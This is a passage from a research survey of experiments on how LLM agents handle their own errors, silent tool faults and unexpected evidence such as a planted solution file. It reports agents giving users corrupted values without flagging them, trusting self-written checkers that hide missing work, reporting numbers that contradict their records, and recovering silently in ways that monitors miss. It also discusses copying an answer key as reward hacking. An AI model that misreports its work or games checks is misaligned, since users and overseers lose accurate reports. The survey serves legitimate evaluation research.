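A model that seems to recognize its own work may be responding to familiar style. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude chose its own code over DeepSeek's 11.8 percentage points more often than a neutral judge did. After the researchers stripped surface features such as comments and layout from both solutions, the difference was −1.1 points. When only one solution had a docstring, a short description of what a function does, Claude chose that one 84% of the time. These results come from choices between two solutions, so they do not explain why the same patch gets different ratings in different turns. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that test software can also leave traces that reveal which turns a model did not write. If similar traces made GPT-5's patches look out of place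 in Claude's turn, the gap between Claude's own work and GPT-5's would partly reflect formatting.

The results are less consistent outside code. For essays the rater had not written, Khullar and colleagues report more lenient shifts than strict ones, but seven of the ten models in their ranking have a negative average bias.

### An error in the model's own reasoning

Models also seem to treat errors differently depending on where the errors come from. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models failed to correct, on average, 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they could correct when the same errors came from outside. The models had the ability to correct more of their own errors, since adding the word "Wait" reduced this blind spot by 89.3% across 14 open models, according to the summary in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026).

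Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, tested whether the position of an error alone affects how often a model rejects it. They planted a wrong claim, such as $5 \times 16 = 96$, in a model's reasoning and asked the model to audit its work. In other conditions, they also repeated the claim, character for character, as a user message, a calculator output, or an entry in the system's memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these external labels significantly increased how often the model explicitly rejected the claim, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Repeating the claim within the model's own reasoning added only 6.7 points in the one setting where they tried it, so drawing attention to the claim was not enough to produce the larger increases.

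The label mainly affected whether the model pointed out the error. Final answers changed little, because models often recalculated correctly without mentioning the mistake. A record of an agent's reasoning can therefore understate how well it catches errors. In a separate test of Qwen2.5-72B, however, the position of the wrong claim also affected the result. On problems the model could solve, it adopted the claim about 83% of the time when the claim was in its own reasoning, and at most 3.3% of the time when the claim came from outside.

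Each combination had only 30 tasks, all chosen because the model had already failed to correct itself, and the models are now old. The wrong claim was also not really the model's own, so the experiment shows an effect of position, not authorship. In Khullar and colleagues' code setting, position alone had little effect. One possible reason for the difference is that a bare sum has no style to suggest someone else wrote it.

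An external label did not always help, either. On arithmetic, Llama-3.3-70B rejected the claim 86.7 points more often when it came from memory, but only 3.3 points more often when it came from the calculator. An agent that relies on tools may therefore scrutinize a wrong tool result no more than its own reasoning.

### False results in the middle of a study

*InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) examines judgement during a longer task. Its system turns a published neuroscience paper into a series of choices. An agent proposes a subtopic and then a study, the system returns the result of a matching study from the paper, and the agent decides whether to repeat the study, explore a new subtopic or draw a conclusion. The system replaces a real result with a plausible one that contradicts the paper, with a probability that the experimenter sets. The agent counts as spotting the false result if it immediately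 asks to repeat the study.

As a control, Cui showed the false results to the same models without any history and asked directly whether each statement was scientifically valid. Many models were right about 50% of the time, as they would be by guessing. During the task, agents sometimes spotted an even smaller share of the false results. Cui plots each model's rates but does not state an average. The models included o3, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

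Cui's explanation is that an agent on a long task has less attention left for doubting its latest result, because it also has to follow a growing history, plan its next step and keep its account of the research coherent. Cui calls this "cognitive tunneling" and adds that agents seem strongly inclined to trust whatever the environment returns.

The comparison doesn't establish this decline, because the two conditions measured different things. An agent loses nothing by calling a statement invalid, but repeating a study uses up a step and delays the work, so an agent might have doubted a result and moved on anyway. Also, 50% is not a natural baseline for a choice among three actions.

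False alarms weaken the conclusion further. Suppose an agent repeats 30% of the studies with false results and 2% of those with real ones. It misses most of the false results, but the gap of 28 percentage points means that it can partly tell them from real ones. A model that calls half of the false statements and half of the real ones invalid catches a larger share of the false ones, but it cannot tell the two apart. Cui reports that agents almost never asked for repeats after real results and asked far more often after false ones. The agents may therefore have been better at telling false results from real ones during the task than in isolation, while needing stronger grounds to act.

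Near-chance performance when the statements were judged in isolation also suggests that they contained little evidence of being false. A careful reader who had not seen the paper might also accept a plausible but false finding about dopamine. Earlier results in an agent's history could have contradicted a false result, but Cui did not measure how often they did. Many of the misses may therefore be due to a lack of evidence. The misses also do not show whether agents are lenient towards their own work, because the results came from the environment.

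### The length and content of a history

A better control would give the agent the same choice after a different history. Xiao and Yu (2026) used such controls in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, with agents that answered questions by searching small collections of documents about fictional people and places. They started each agent with a record of ten search steps along a dead end, a record of ten neutral steps of the same form and length, or no record. They then measured whether the agent switched to a productive line of search.

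Eight of the nine models in this comparison switched as often with the neutral history as with no history, while Qwen3-Next switched 13 percentage points less often. Compared with the neutral history, the dead-end history reduced switching by 4 to 17 points in seven models and by 63.5 points in Qwen3-Next, with no change in MiniMax M2.5. The history's content therefore mattered more than its length, which fits pressure towards coherence better than plain distraction. However, eight models always switched after the neutral history, so the task was too easy to reveal a small effect of length.

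Xiao and Yu also described identical past work as either the agent's own or someone else's, and detected no difference in switching for any of ten models. This is evidence only against favouritism triggered by a statement of ownership, and Khullar and colleagues had already found that such statements had little effect. The steps appeared in the same format in both versions of Xiao and Yu's test, so it could not show whether format affects favouritism.

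Mentioning an earlier investment may not be enough to keep a model on a bad course. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), gpt-oss-120B advised on whether to continue projects with poor prospects in hypothetical scenarios. Adding a sentence about past spending did not noticeably change its advice, though it has a large effect on people. The dead-end searches differ because they fill the agent's record with the failed approach itself, which gives the model a pattern to continue.

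### Agents that check their own projects

Coding agents that build on their own earlier work rarely notice its faults. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had ten agents each extend software features over two to ten stages, without seeing the results of the hidden tests. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error. When an agent's own last test failed, it blamed something unrelated or already broken in 321 of 367 cases. It had checked this in only 23 of those cases, by running the same test on the code from before its changes.

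The agents' self-tests were poor evidence of whether their new code worked. Stages that ended with a passing self-test passed the hidden tests for new behaviour 52.7% of the time, compared with 45.2% for stages that ended with a failing one. An agent that dismissed a failing test, apparently out of trust in its own work, was therefore often right that its new code worked, even if it had not checked.

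A crowded context probably explains little of this. Among stages with similar numbers of tool calls, Wang and colleagues found that agents did 5 to 6 percentage points worse when the system had condensed the earlier conversation to save space. The gap between stages that followed a success and those that followed a failure was 47.6 points. These are correlations, and harder features could produce part of the larger gap, although a similar gap remained when the researchers compared agents on the same stage of the same task.

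Research agents show similar habits. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked nine agents to write follow-up papers in directions proposed by scientists, mostly from US national laboratories. None of the 135 papers met all of the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, often because they reported numbers that contradicted the records. The researchers then read the records of 64 randomly chosen submissions and found "lenient self-verification" in 58. They define this as treating a limited check as proof that a broader requirement has been met, or accepting a result despite contrary evidence. Because the definition covers both lacking evidence and failing to use it, the count doesn't show how often each occurred.

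One case comes close to over-trust in a self-made tool. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of methods at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. It then wrote a program to check whether all the experiments had finished, using the list in the launch script. The program reported "41/41" complete, although four planned experiments were missing from the list. Lee and colleagues note that the agent kept trusting this program in later reviews. Comparing the program's list with the original plan would have exposed the gap, though the plan may no longer have been in the agent's context. The agent might have trusted someone else's checker just as much.

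### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have planted the same fault in a tool an agent wrote and in a tool it was given, then compared how often the agent noticed. The claim that agents over-trust their tools because they wrote them has therefore not been tested separately from other explanations.

If agents often accepted wrong results from tools they had built, that would not show that building the tools caused the problem, because agents also accept wrong results from tools that people supply. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), agents adopted corrupted web search results 68.0% of the time. Cao and colleagues' comparison of monitors written by the original session and by a fresh session is a closer test, but it varied who wrote the monitor, while agents wrote all the programs. Codex could also recognise its programs' failures when it later saw the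 records, which suggests that writing the programs did not leave it unable to judge them.

Khullar and colleagues' result is hard to apply to tools, because a tool's output normally comes back as a tool message, whoever wrote the code. The code appears in the agent's own turn only during the session when the agent writes it. When the agent retrieves it from a library in a later session, it arrives as text from outside. If the text's position matters as much as their experiment suggests, an agent should be most lenient just after writing a tool, when it decides whether to save it, and less lenient each time it uses the tool later. Nobody seems to have tested this prediction.

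To test this directly, researchers could collect tools with faults that agents introduced naturally, then give each tool to the session that wrote it, a fresh session of the same model, and a different model of similar ability. If the original session missed more faults than the fresh one, the cause would be either writing the tool or the history around it. Researchers could separate these by adding a session that works through the same history but receives the tool ready-made. If the fresh session also missed more faults than the different model, the likelier cause would be a misunderstanding that all copies of the model share. The faults would have to show in the output, for example as a total smaller than one of its parts, because otherwise every session would miss them for lack of evidence.

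## Tool failures with and without an error message

When people supply the tools, an agent that accepts a wrong result cannot be favouring its own work. Experiments with supplied tools therefore test whether agents notice a failure at all, and how much that depends on an error message. Researchers usually use fault injection, making a chosen call to a working tool fail. Kraishan used this method to compare loud failures, which come with an error message, with quiet ones, which do not.

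### Planting a fault in the middle of a task

The tasks come from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark in which a user makes a series of requests and the agent handles them with tools for jobs such as managing files, trading shares, booking travel and sending messages. Kraishan placed a layer of code between the agent and these tools. It passed calls through unchanged until a set point in the task, made one call fail, then let later calls work normally. The median fault came at the third step. Three of the four types of fault were loud (a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter). In the fourth, silent corruption, the layer altered the result that the agent received but left the environment correct.

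The six models formed three pairs. Each pair had a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before it acts, and a model from the same family that does not. The pairs were Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without its thinking mode, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and two versions of Qwen3. Each model ran 240 trials, attempting 24 tasks twice under each fault and twice with no fault. The Claude pair then repeated all its trials with an extra line in its instructions, which brought the total across all models to 1,920. Excluding trials in which the agent never called the tool that was due to fail left 1,694.

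Kraishan measured four things separately:

- **Noticing:** the agent treats the result as a problem. A language model judges this from the call, the result and what the agent said next, without knowing whether there was a fault.
- **Replanning:** the agent's next action differs from the failed one, in its tool or its arguments.
- **Recovery:** the environment ends in the same state as in a fault-free run by the same model.
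- **Repetition:** after the fault, the agent calls the same tool three or more times in a row.

The judge's verdicts on noticing are usable but imperfect. Kraishan also labelled 92 trials by hand, and the judge's verdicts matched those labels 85.9% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.69.

### An error message or a plausible wrong value

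| What the tool returned | Trials | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit error | 936 | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% |
| A correct result | 306 | 26.8% |

Kraishan expresses the gap between loud and quiet failures as Cohen's $h$, which compares two proportions after stretching the scale near 0% and 100%:

$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{0.913} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{0.588} \approx 2.543 - 1.748 \approx 0.80.$$

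An effect size of 0.8 is conventionally considered large. The three faults with error messages had almost the same rates (91.6%, 91.2% and 91.2%), although one requires a retry, another a different tool and the third a corrected call. This suggests that agents react mainly to the presence of an error message. Timing does not explain the gap between faults with and without error messages, because timeouts and corruption both occurred at a median of the second step.

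The figure of 58.8% probably overstates how often agents caught the corruption, since they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the call had worked. Suppose they would have done so equally often under corruption, for unrelated reasons. The share $p$ of corruptions that themselves prompted a report then satisfies

$$0.588 = p + (1-p)\times 0.268,$$

which gives about 44%. The same correction lowers the loud figure only to 88%. This is a rough estimate. The baseline comes from the midpoint of fault-free runs, whereas corruption usually came earlier, and with only 24 tasks the 95% interval for quiet failures runs from 46 to 71%.

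Kraishan's description of the missed corruptions as over-trust fits only some of them. In some trials, the wrong value conflicted with something the agent could check, such as a fuel level above the tank's capacity or a list that was shorter than it had been a moment before. Sometimes the agent smoothed over the inconsistency in its report to the user. But a share price wrong by 20% may look ordinary if the agent has no other price to compare it with. The results don't show how many corrupted values the agent could have detected from the context, so some misses may reflect a lack of evidence.

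### Reasoning models

The reasoning models noticed fewer faults than their siblings but changed their next action more often. Recovery rates did not clearly differ. The table gives the differences in percentage points (reasoning model minus sibling).

| Family | Noticing | Replanning | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −6.2 | +4.3 | −1.9 |
| DeepSeek | −4.0 | +8.7 | −3.2 |
| Qwen3 | −16.6 | +17.8 | −2.5 |
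| All pairs | −9.3 | +10.4 | −2.4 |

Kraishan suggests that deliberation helps a model find another course of action more than it helps the model check a value. That is possible, but the study's measures of noticing and replanning could produce the same pattern. The study counts an agent as noticing a problem only if the agent mentions it, and a reasoning model may be more likely to deal with a fault without mentioning it. The study also counts any change in the next action as replanning, even when an agent overlooks a corrupted number and continues to the next step of its original plan. Sensibly retrying the same call after a timeout does not count as replanning.

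It is safer to conclude that the reasoning models commented on faults less often and showed no visible advantage in recovering from them. Even this conclusion rests on three pairs of small or older models. Qwen3 is the only family with clear differences between its own models. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so those calls never ran.

### What noticing is worth

Even without faults, two runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Recovery was slightly below that baseline after timeouts (59.6%), renamed parameters (59.2%) and corruption (60.4%), but these differences could be due to chance. Only a missing tool clearly lowered recovery, to 39.9%.

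The figure for corruption is less reassuring than it looks because it can count false answers as recoveries. The layer alters what the agent reads but not the environment, so an agent can tell the user the wrong fuel level and still finish with the environment in the right state, which counts as a recovery.

Within the same type of fault, the odds of recovery were about 1.5 times as high when the agent noticed the fault. After also adjusting for the model, the ratio fell to about 1.3 and was no longer distinguishable from no effect. The overall recovery rates, 55.6% when agents noticed the fault and 55.7% when they did not, are misleading because they mix faults that are easy to notice but hard to recover from with faults of the opposite kind.

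Noticing a fault may help so little partly because agents often respond to the symptom. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined failed runs and found 34 in which the agent responded to the fault, usually by making a new plan or retrying. None of these responses fully removed the error, and four removed part of it. The agent typically changed its next action but kept its mistaken belief, so the problem came back in another form. Because the sample leaves out successful repairs, it shows how recovery goes wrong but not how often.

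### Telling an agent to check

The extra line in the Claude pair's instructions was a request to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was what the agent expected. It had no detectable effect. The share of failures noticed rose by 0.6 points in the standard model and 2.5 points in the reasoning model, both small enough to be due to chance. For quiet failures, the share went from 60.6% to 59.6%.

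An earlier experiment had found that a similar prompt could greatly improve accuracy. In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave models arithmetic problems along with a broken calculator's answers, which had a wrong digit, magnitude or sign. Without a warning, models often copied the wrong answer and invented a justification for it. The researchers then added a disclaimer that the tool "can sometimes give incorrect answers" and asked the models to verify the output. When models reasoned step by step, this raised accuracy from 46% to 81% for GPT-3.5 and from 60% to 84% for Command-R+, but only from 86% to 89% for GPT-4 and from 93% to 95% for Gemini 1.5.

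Kraishan points out that those models dealt with a single output, whereas an agent has to spot an anomaly while carrying out a plan. Other differences probably matter too:

- The disclaimer gave the models new information, that the tool could be wrong. Kraishan's line asked for a check without giving a reason to expect a fault.
- A model can redo a sum such as $9 \times (20+7)$ by itself. It usually cannot work out a fuel level or an account balance without asking the tool again.
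- The models that gained most had the most room to improve. GPT-4 gained three points, which is about as small as the changes in the Claude pair.
- The accuracy figures cover only wrong outputs, so they include no penalty for needless suspicion. When Sun and colleagues mixed in correct outputs and asked models to accept or reject each one, warnings made the smaller models reject many correct results.

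Newer experiments suggest that the null result does not hold for stronger models. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 400 tasks, 300 of which could be solved in more than one way. They made tools fail with or without an error message, either once or permanently, and ran each model with a standard prompt and with one that warned of possible failures. The table shows the share of tasks that agents solved with each prompt when a tool failed only once, so calling it again would have worked.

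| Model | No fault: standard / alerted | Loud fault: standard / alerted | Quiet fault: standard / alerted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% / 69% | 60% / 65% | 7% / 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% / 76% | 49% / 76% | 6% / 28% |
| GLM-5.1 | 76% / 75% | 60% / 66% | 8% / 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 57% / 56% | 37% / 44% | 10% / 9% |

With the standard prompt, quiet faults reduced the performance of every model in the table far more than loud ones did. The alert helped the two strongest models a lot but did not help MiniMax-M2.7, and it had little downside when the tools worked. Retrying cannot explain all of the gain, because Gemini also rose from 9% to 34% on permanent quiet faults, which a retry does not fix.

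The alert did not tell Gemini which value was wrong, so Gemini must have had access to the evidence in many of the tasks it failed with the standard prompt. Those failures make a stronger case for over-trust than Kraishan's misses do. But even with the alert, Gemini solved far fewer tasks with quiet faults than without them. Among the tested models, success on ordinary tasks also rose 3.66 times as fast with model size as the ability to cope with faults did.

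The wording of the instructions probably matters as well as the model's strength. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, the paragraph that helped Codex write better checks explained what an alarm was for, whereas Kraishan's line only asked for a check. Designers can also avoid relying on the model to notice failures. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) shows that code testing each result against a contract can reveal some failures that produce no error message.

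### Wrong results that one more query would expose

A data-analysis agent can often check a suspicious result against the source data. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, tested whether agents do this. They used a program between the agent and its tools to alter a returned result while leaving the source table unchanged. In one task, the agent asks which store had the highest revenue. It receives the correct amount, $450,000, with the wrong store's name. The amount is plausible, so checking its size would not reveal the error, but checking the original rows would.

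Three agent frameworks running a GPT model succeeded on 92 to 99% of 118 tasks when tools returned correct results, but on 59 to 67% when the results were altered. Tao and Yin call it blind compliance when an agent gives the altered answer without remarking on an anomaly or gathering fresh evidence. In runs on 34 numerical tasks where an altered result reached the agent, the rate of blind compliance was 17 to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 24 to 68% for Qwen3.6-35B and 38 to 79% for GPT-5.4-mini, depending on the framework.

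These agents did not have the contrary evidence in their context, but they could have obtained it with one query. Their situation differs from that of an agent that could never get the evidence, or one that read it and ignored it. Whether not looking counts as over-trust depends on how much checking is reasonable, since an agent that verified every result would take much longer.

Tao and Yin also tested whether telling a model to verify its answer helps more than having it start again. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 89% of the tasks with altered results in one attempt. When it started again without seeing its first answer, it solved 100%. When it received its first answer as an untrusted claim to verify, it solved 90%, and 97% when it also got a checklist of things to look for.

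The scoring may explain why verification appeared to do worse. On 20 of the tasks, the automatic scorer gave the version without a checklist a success rate of 80%, but human raters put it at 100%. The more secure finding is that telling the agent to verify showed no advantage over an ordinary retry. The second attempt worked so well because the program altered only one result, so the agent could read correct data the next time. Running two attempts roughly doubled the time per task, from 17 to 36 seconds.

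Checking helped much less when later results could also be wrong. Among 1,572 runs with repeated alterations, Tao and Yin found 101 in which the agent made a relevant check and still gave the altered answer. In 78 of these, every relevant check had returned altered data. In a controlled test on 24 tasks, each run twice, agents that reviewed their earlier work with fresh, correct data were right in 47 of 48 runs, and agents that started again with such data were right in all 48. When the fresh data was still fully altered, neither group was right in any run.

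### Recovery without a word

An agent can also recover from a wrong result without mentioning it. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* (2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, started from runs in which agents had correctly answered questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require several facts from Wikipedia. In 3,175 runs with three models, the researchers replaced one tool result that the answer depended on, using six kinds of alteration, and let the agent continue with working tools.

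In 87.5% of the judged runs, the agent still reached the correct answer, and in 54.8% it did so without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. If both percentages refer to the same set of runs, about five out of eight recoveries came without that acknowledgment. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94 to 98% of runs across conditions, and Llama-3.3-70B in 71 to 78%. Agents often noticed missing or plainly irrelevant evidence, but usually missed wrong evidence that read fluently.

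A silent recovery has several possible explanations. The agent may have noticed the error but not mentioned it in its text, in which case studies like Kraishan's undercount noticing. It may have missed the error, with later results outweighing the false one. Or it may have known the answer from its training. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to this last explanation. In that study, GPT-4o scored 52.7 out of 100 on HotpotQA questions when its search tool returned no evidence, compared with 65.8 when the tool worked.

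The same study found that Qwen2.5-7B could mostly recover from an early misleading search result if it could get correct ones afterwards. It scored 39.1 in that case, compared with 44.8 with a working search tool. It scored 22.3 with no evidence and 4.7 when every search returned paragraphs from the wrong pages, so persistent false evidence was much worse than none. Prompts that urged scepticism brought only modest gains.

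When an agent recovers silently from a tool failure, a monitor will miss the failure if it looks in the agent's text for remarks about problems or checks only for wrong final answers. The tool stays faulty, and the next task that uses it may not provide later evidence that lets the agent correct the error.

### Explicit errors and the search for another way

A clear error message lets the agent notice that a tool has failed, but the agent still has to find another way to do the task. In *Hell or High Water*, Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 830 database questions and 4,450 functions in which every question has at least two separate solutions. They disabled the first relevant function the agent tried, but at least one other solution still worked. The agent then received a message such as "function_987 is currently unavailable. Please try a different function."

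| Model | Accuracy without failures | Accuracy with failures |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3% | 23.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.1% | 35.3% |

Tool failures reduced every model's accuracy by more than a third, including that of the larger models, which did better overall. These models are now old, so their accuracy is weak evidence about current agents, but the breakdown of their mistakes is more informative. In 53 to 66% of failed attempts, the agent's search never returned the right function. When Wang and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5 only the three functions it needed, with no search required, tool failures lowered its accuracy only slightly.

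So most of these agents probably understood the message well enough but could not find a substitute among thousands of functions. Agents also varied in how readily they gave up. When the researchers left only irrelevant functions, making the task impossible, Llama 3.3 often stopped early, while Qwen 2.5 generally kept trying.

### Why small models repeat a failed call

In Kraishan's experiment, agents called the same tool three or more times in a row after 12.5 to 22.2% of faults, depending on the type of fault. They usually changed the arguments between calls, and made the identical call three times in a row in under 2% of trials. Much smaller models are more prone to exact repetition. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) investigated why, using six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters.

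After a failed call, the harness normally adds both the call and its error message to the model's context. To see whether this record discourages a repeat, Gumaan compared the probability of writing the same call before and after the failure:

$$G = \log \pi(a \mid C) - \log \pi(a \mid C \oplus (a,o)).$$

Here $\pi(a \mid C)$ is the probability that the model writes call $a$ in context $C$, and $C \oplus (a,o)$ is the same context with the failed call and its error message $o$ added. $G$ is positive if the record works as intended, but it was negative for all six models. When the models chose among four fixed calls, the average probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after it.

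The record could have this effect because the model misunderstands the error or because it tends to copy text it has just seen. To separate the two, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral reply $o_0$, which acknowledges the call without saying whether it worked. The total increase then splits into two parts:

$$\begin{aligned}-G = {}& \big[\log \pi(a \mid C \oplus (a,o_0)) - \log \pi(a \mid C)\big] \\ & + \big[\log \pi(a \mid C \oplus (a,o)) - \log \pi(a \mid C \oplus (a,o_0))\big].\end{aligned}$$

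The first bracket is the effect of having the call in the context, and the second is the effect of the error message. For the largest model, SmolLM2-1.7B, the call's presence contributes 11.67 of the total 13.91, and the error message contributes 2.24. Across the study, the call's presence accounts for 83% of the effect.

In this setting, the error message made models slightly more likely to repeat the failed call, perhaps because it named the tool and its arguments again. In a second setting, where models repaired Python programs, real error messages made repeats slightly less likely. The models could therefore make some use of the message, but their tendency to copy was much stronger. Since a model repeats the call mainly because the text of the call is there to copy, "over-trust" is a poor description of this failure.

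Gumaan then let Qwen2.5-0.5B work freely on 24 tasks and varied what the harness did after a failed call:

| What the harness does | Failed calls that exactly repeat an earlier failed call | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the call and the error | 31% | 42% |
| Also tells the model not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 58% |
| Replaces the call with a short description of the failure | 16% | 33% |
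| Prevents the model from writing the same call again | 8% | 42% |
| Deletes the failed attempt | 80% | 33% |

Deleting the failed attempt worked worst because it restored the context that had produced the call. The model always chose the most likely next word, so the same context led to the same call. A model that samples its words at random would repeat the call less often.

With so few tasks, only the rise to 80% and the fall to 8% are clear changes in repetition when the harness made a single change. Telling the model not to repeat calls raised the number of solved tasks, but Gumaan could not identify why. Blocking repeated calls did not change that number. In one run, the blocked model kept the same faulty call and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument.

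Within each model family, the larger models had a weaker tendency to copy the failed call, but this study doesn't show whether the tendency persists in models hundreds of times larger. Agents in Kraishan's trials rarely repeated a call exactly, which suggests that this tendency explains little of what they did after a fault.

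## Unexpected evidence that agents see and do not use

Agents that react to error messages may still ignore less familiar evidence. In the experiments with faults in the tool layer, the anomaly was always a bad result. An environment can also contain something the agent was not looking for, such as an unfamiliar file or a changed setting. Two experiments from 2026 put such evidence where agents would find it and measured separately whether they saw it and what they did next.

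### A solution left in the environment

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed a complete solution to each task in the agent's environment without telling the agent. They call this method solution injection and use it to test environmental curiosity, the ability to recognise and investigate unexpected but relevant observations. They reason that an agent that overlooks a labelled solution is unlikely to pick up the subtler clues in real environments.

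The researchers used three benchmarks. Terminal-Bench contains command-line tasks such as processing files or administering a server, and SWE-Bench Verified contains real issues from open-source projects. In both, they added the solution to the working directory as a script named `solution.sh`. In AppWorld, the suite of simulated apps, they added a `solution` command to the program the agent uses to access the apps. According to the program's help text, the command "returns the complete solution to this task".

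Each agent attempted each task $n = 10$ times. An attempt counts as a discovery if a command brought the solution into the agent's context, and as an interaction if any of the agent's commands referred to the solution, whether to read it or to run it. If $c$ of the $n$ attempts at a task are discoveries, then

$$\text{discovery@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\left[1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right].$$

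The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts drawn at random from the ten include no discovery. Interaction@$k$ uses the same formula, with $c$ counting interactions. If an agent uses the solution in three of ten attempts, its interaction@1 is 30% and its interaction@5 is 92%.

The table gives both rates for $k=1$. Command A is a Cohere model that the researchers had fine-tuned on tasks like those in Terminal-Bench.

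| Benchmark | Model | Discovery | Interaction | Tasks solved without / with the solution present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | GLM-4.7 | 78.6% | 49.9% | 44.6% / 62.0% |
| Terminal-Bench | gpt-oss-120b | 81.2% | 37.1% | 44.5% / 55.9% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command A | 79.7% | 50.3% | 28.0% / 45.1% |
| SWE-Bench | GLM-4.7 | 53.4% | 5.9% | 63.1% / 63.5% |
| SWE-Bench | gpt-oss-120b | 98.2% | 17.4% | 45.9% / 46.9% |
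| SWE-Bench | Command A | 93.9% | 14.8% | n/a / 42.2% |
| AppWorld | GLM-4.7 | 100.0% | 0.3% | 63.3% / 62.3% |
| AppWorld | gpt-oss-120b | 97.5% | 0.5% | 40.5% / 43.1% |
| AppWorld | Command A | 90.8% | 6.3% | 34.7% / 34.5% |

"Discovery" means different things in these rows. On Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench, the agent typically saw a file name in a directory listing and would have had to open the file to learn its contents. On AppWorld, it read a plain description of what the command would do, so that result is the clearest case of agents receiving evidence and not using it.

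Behaviour also varied a lot between attempts. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution at least once in ten attempts on 82.5% of tasks, so it was usually able to use it. On AppWorld, it did so on only 5.3% of tasks.

### Tools, reasoning, prompts and training

On SWE-Bench, Engländer and colleagues compared agents that had only a command line with agents that also had a dedicated file-editing tool. They ran both setups in two harnesses, Terminus and SWE-agent, with the solution present. The version of Command A they used here was fine-tuned on software tasks.

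| Model and harness | Interaction: command line / with editor | Tasks solved: command line / with editor |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Terminus | 17.4% / 11.3% | 46.9% / 50.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, SWE-agent | 16.0% / 8.4% | 12.0% / 48.6% |
| Command A, Terminus | 21.5% / 19.0% | 42.7% / 44.6% |
| Command A, SWE-agent | 11.1% / 5.4% | 25.2% / 35.2% |

The editor raised task scores and lowered interaction in all four comparisons, although it halved interaction only in SWE-agent. Agents that used the solution turned to it at about the same point with the editor (a median of step 18) as without it (step 15), so the editor mainly made them less likely to look, rather than slower to do so. Engländer and colleagues suspect that agents with an editor go straight to editing instead of examining their surroundings. An agent that is making good progress also has less reason to open a stray file.

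Engländer and colleagues also say that the configurations that maximise curiosity score best on the unmodified benchmarks. That holds for the prompts they tried, but the editor is a clear exception.

More reasoning raised the interaction rate on two of the three benchmarks. When gpt-oss-120b went from low to high reasoning effort, the rate rose from 11.1% to 37.1% on Terminal-Bench and from 0.8% to 17.4% on SWE-Bench, but stayed below 1% on AppWorld. In the Terminal-Bench attempts where the agent had seen the file, the rate rose from 18% to 46%, so the increase there did not come only from finding the file more often.

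Prompts had a smaller effect. With a basic prompt, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 23.1% of attempts on Terminal-Bench. An instruction to explore first raised this to 29.3%. Adding "Be curious" and a warning against assuming that the given approach was the best one raised it only to 30.1%. The most effective prompt required the agent to "investigate every file you discovered". It produced the 37.1% in the first table and also raised success on the unmodified benchmark from 40.0% to 44.5%. Even so, in more than half of the attempts where it came across `solution.sh`, the agent disobeyed an explicit instruction to look at it, which is a failure to follow instructions as much as a lack of curiosity.

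To study the effect of training data, the researchers compared versions of Command A fine-tuned on different sets of successful runs. On AppWorld, the version trained on AppWorld tasks solved more tasks in a single attempt than the version trained on the broader Terminal-Bench-like set (44.2% against 34.5%). But over ten attempts, it used the solution on fewer tasks (26.9% against 41.5%) and solved slightly fewer (about 66% against 69%). Narrow training seems to have taught it one reliable way of working and made it less likely to try others. Training in the same domain does not always make a model use the solution less. On SWE-Bench, the version trained on software tasks used it more often than the version trained on terminal tasks.

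Three attempts to train for curiosity directly did not raise interaction rates. The researchers selected runs with inquisitive first turns, removed files and restored them partway through a task, and inserted misleading turns that the agent had to recover from. They suspect ordinary training runs contribute to the problem, because in successful examples the environment nearly always returns what the agent expected.

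### Whether agents avoided cheating or a trap

An agent might leave `solution.sh` alone because it looks like a trap or an answer key left in by mistake. Using an answer key often counts as misconduct. For example, *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces guidance for judging agents that lists copying from a `solution/` directory as reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. A model trained to avoid reward hacking could therefore have a low interaction rate for a good reason.

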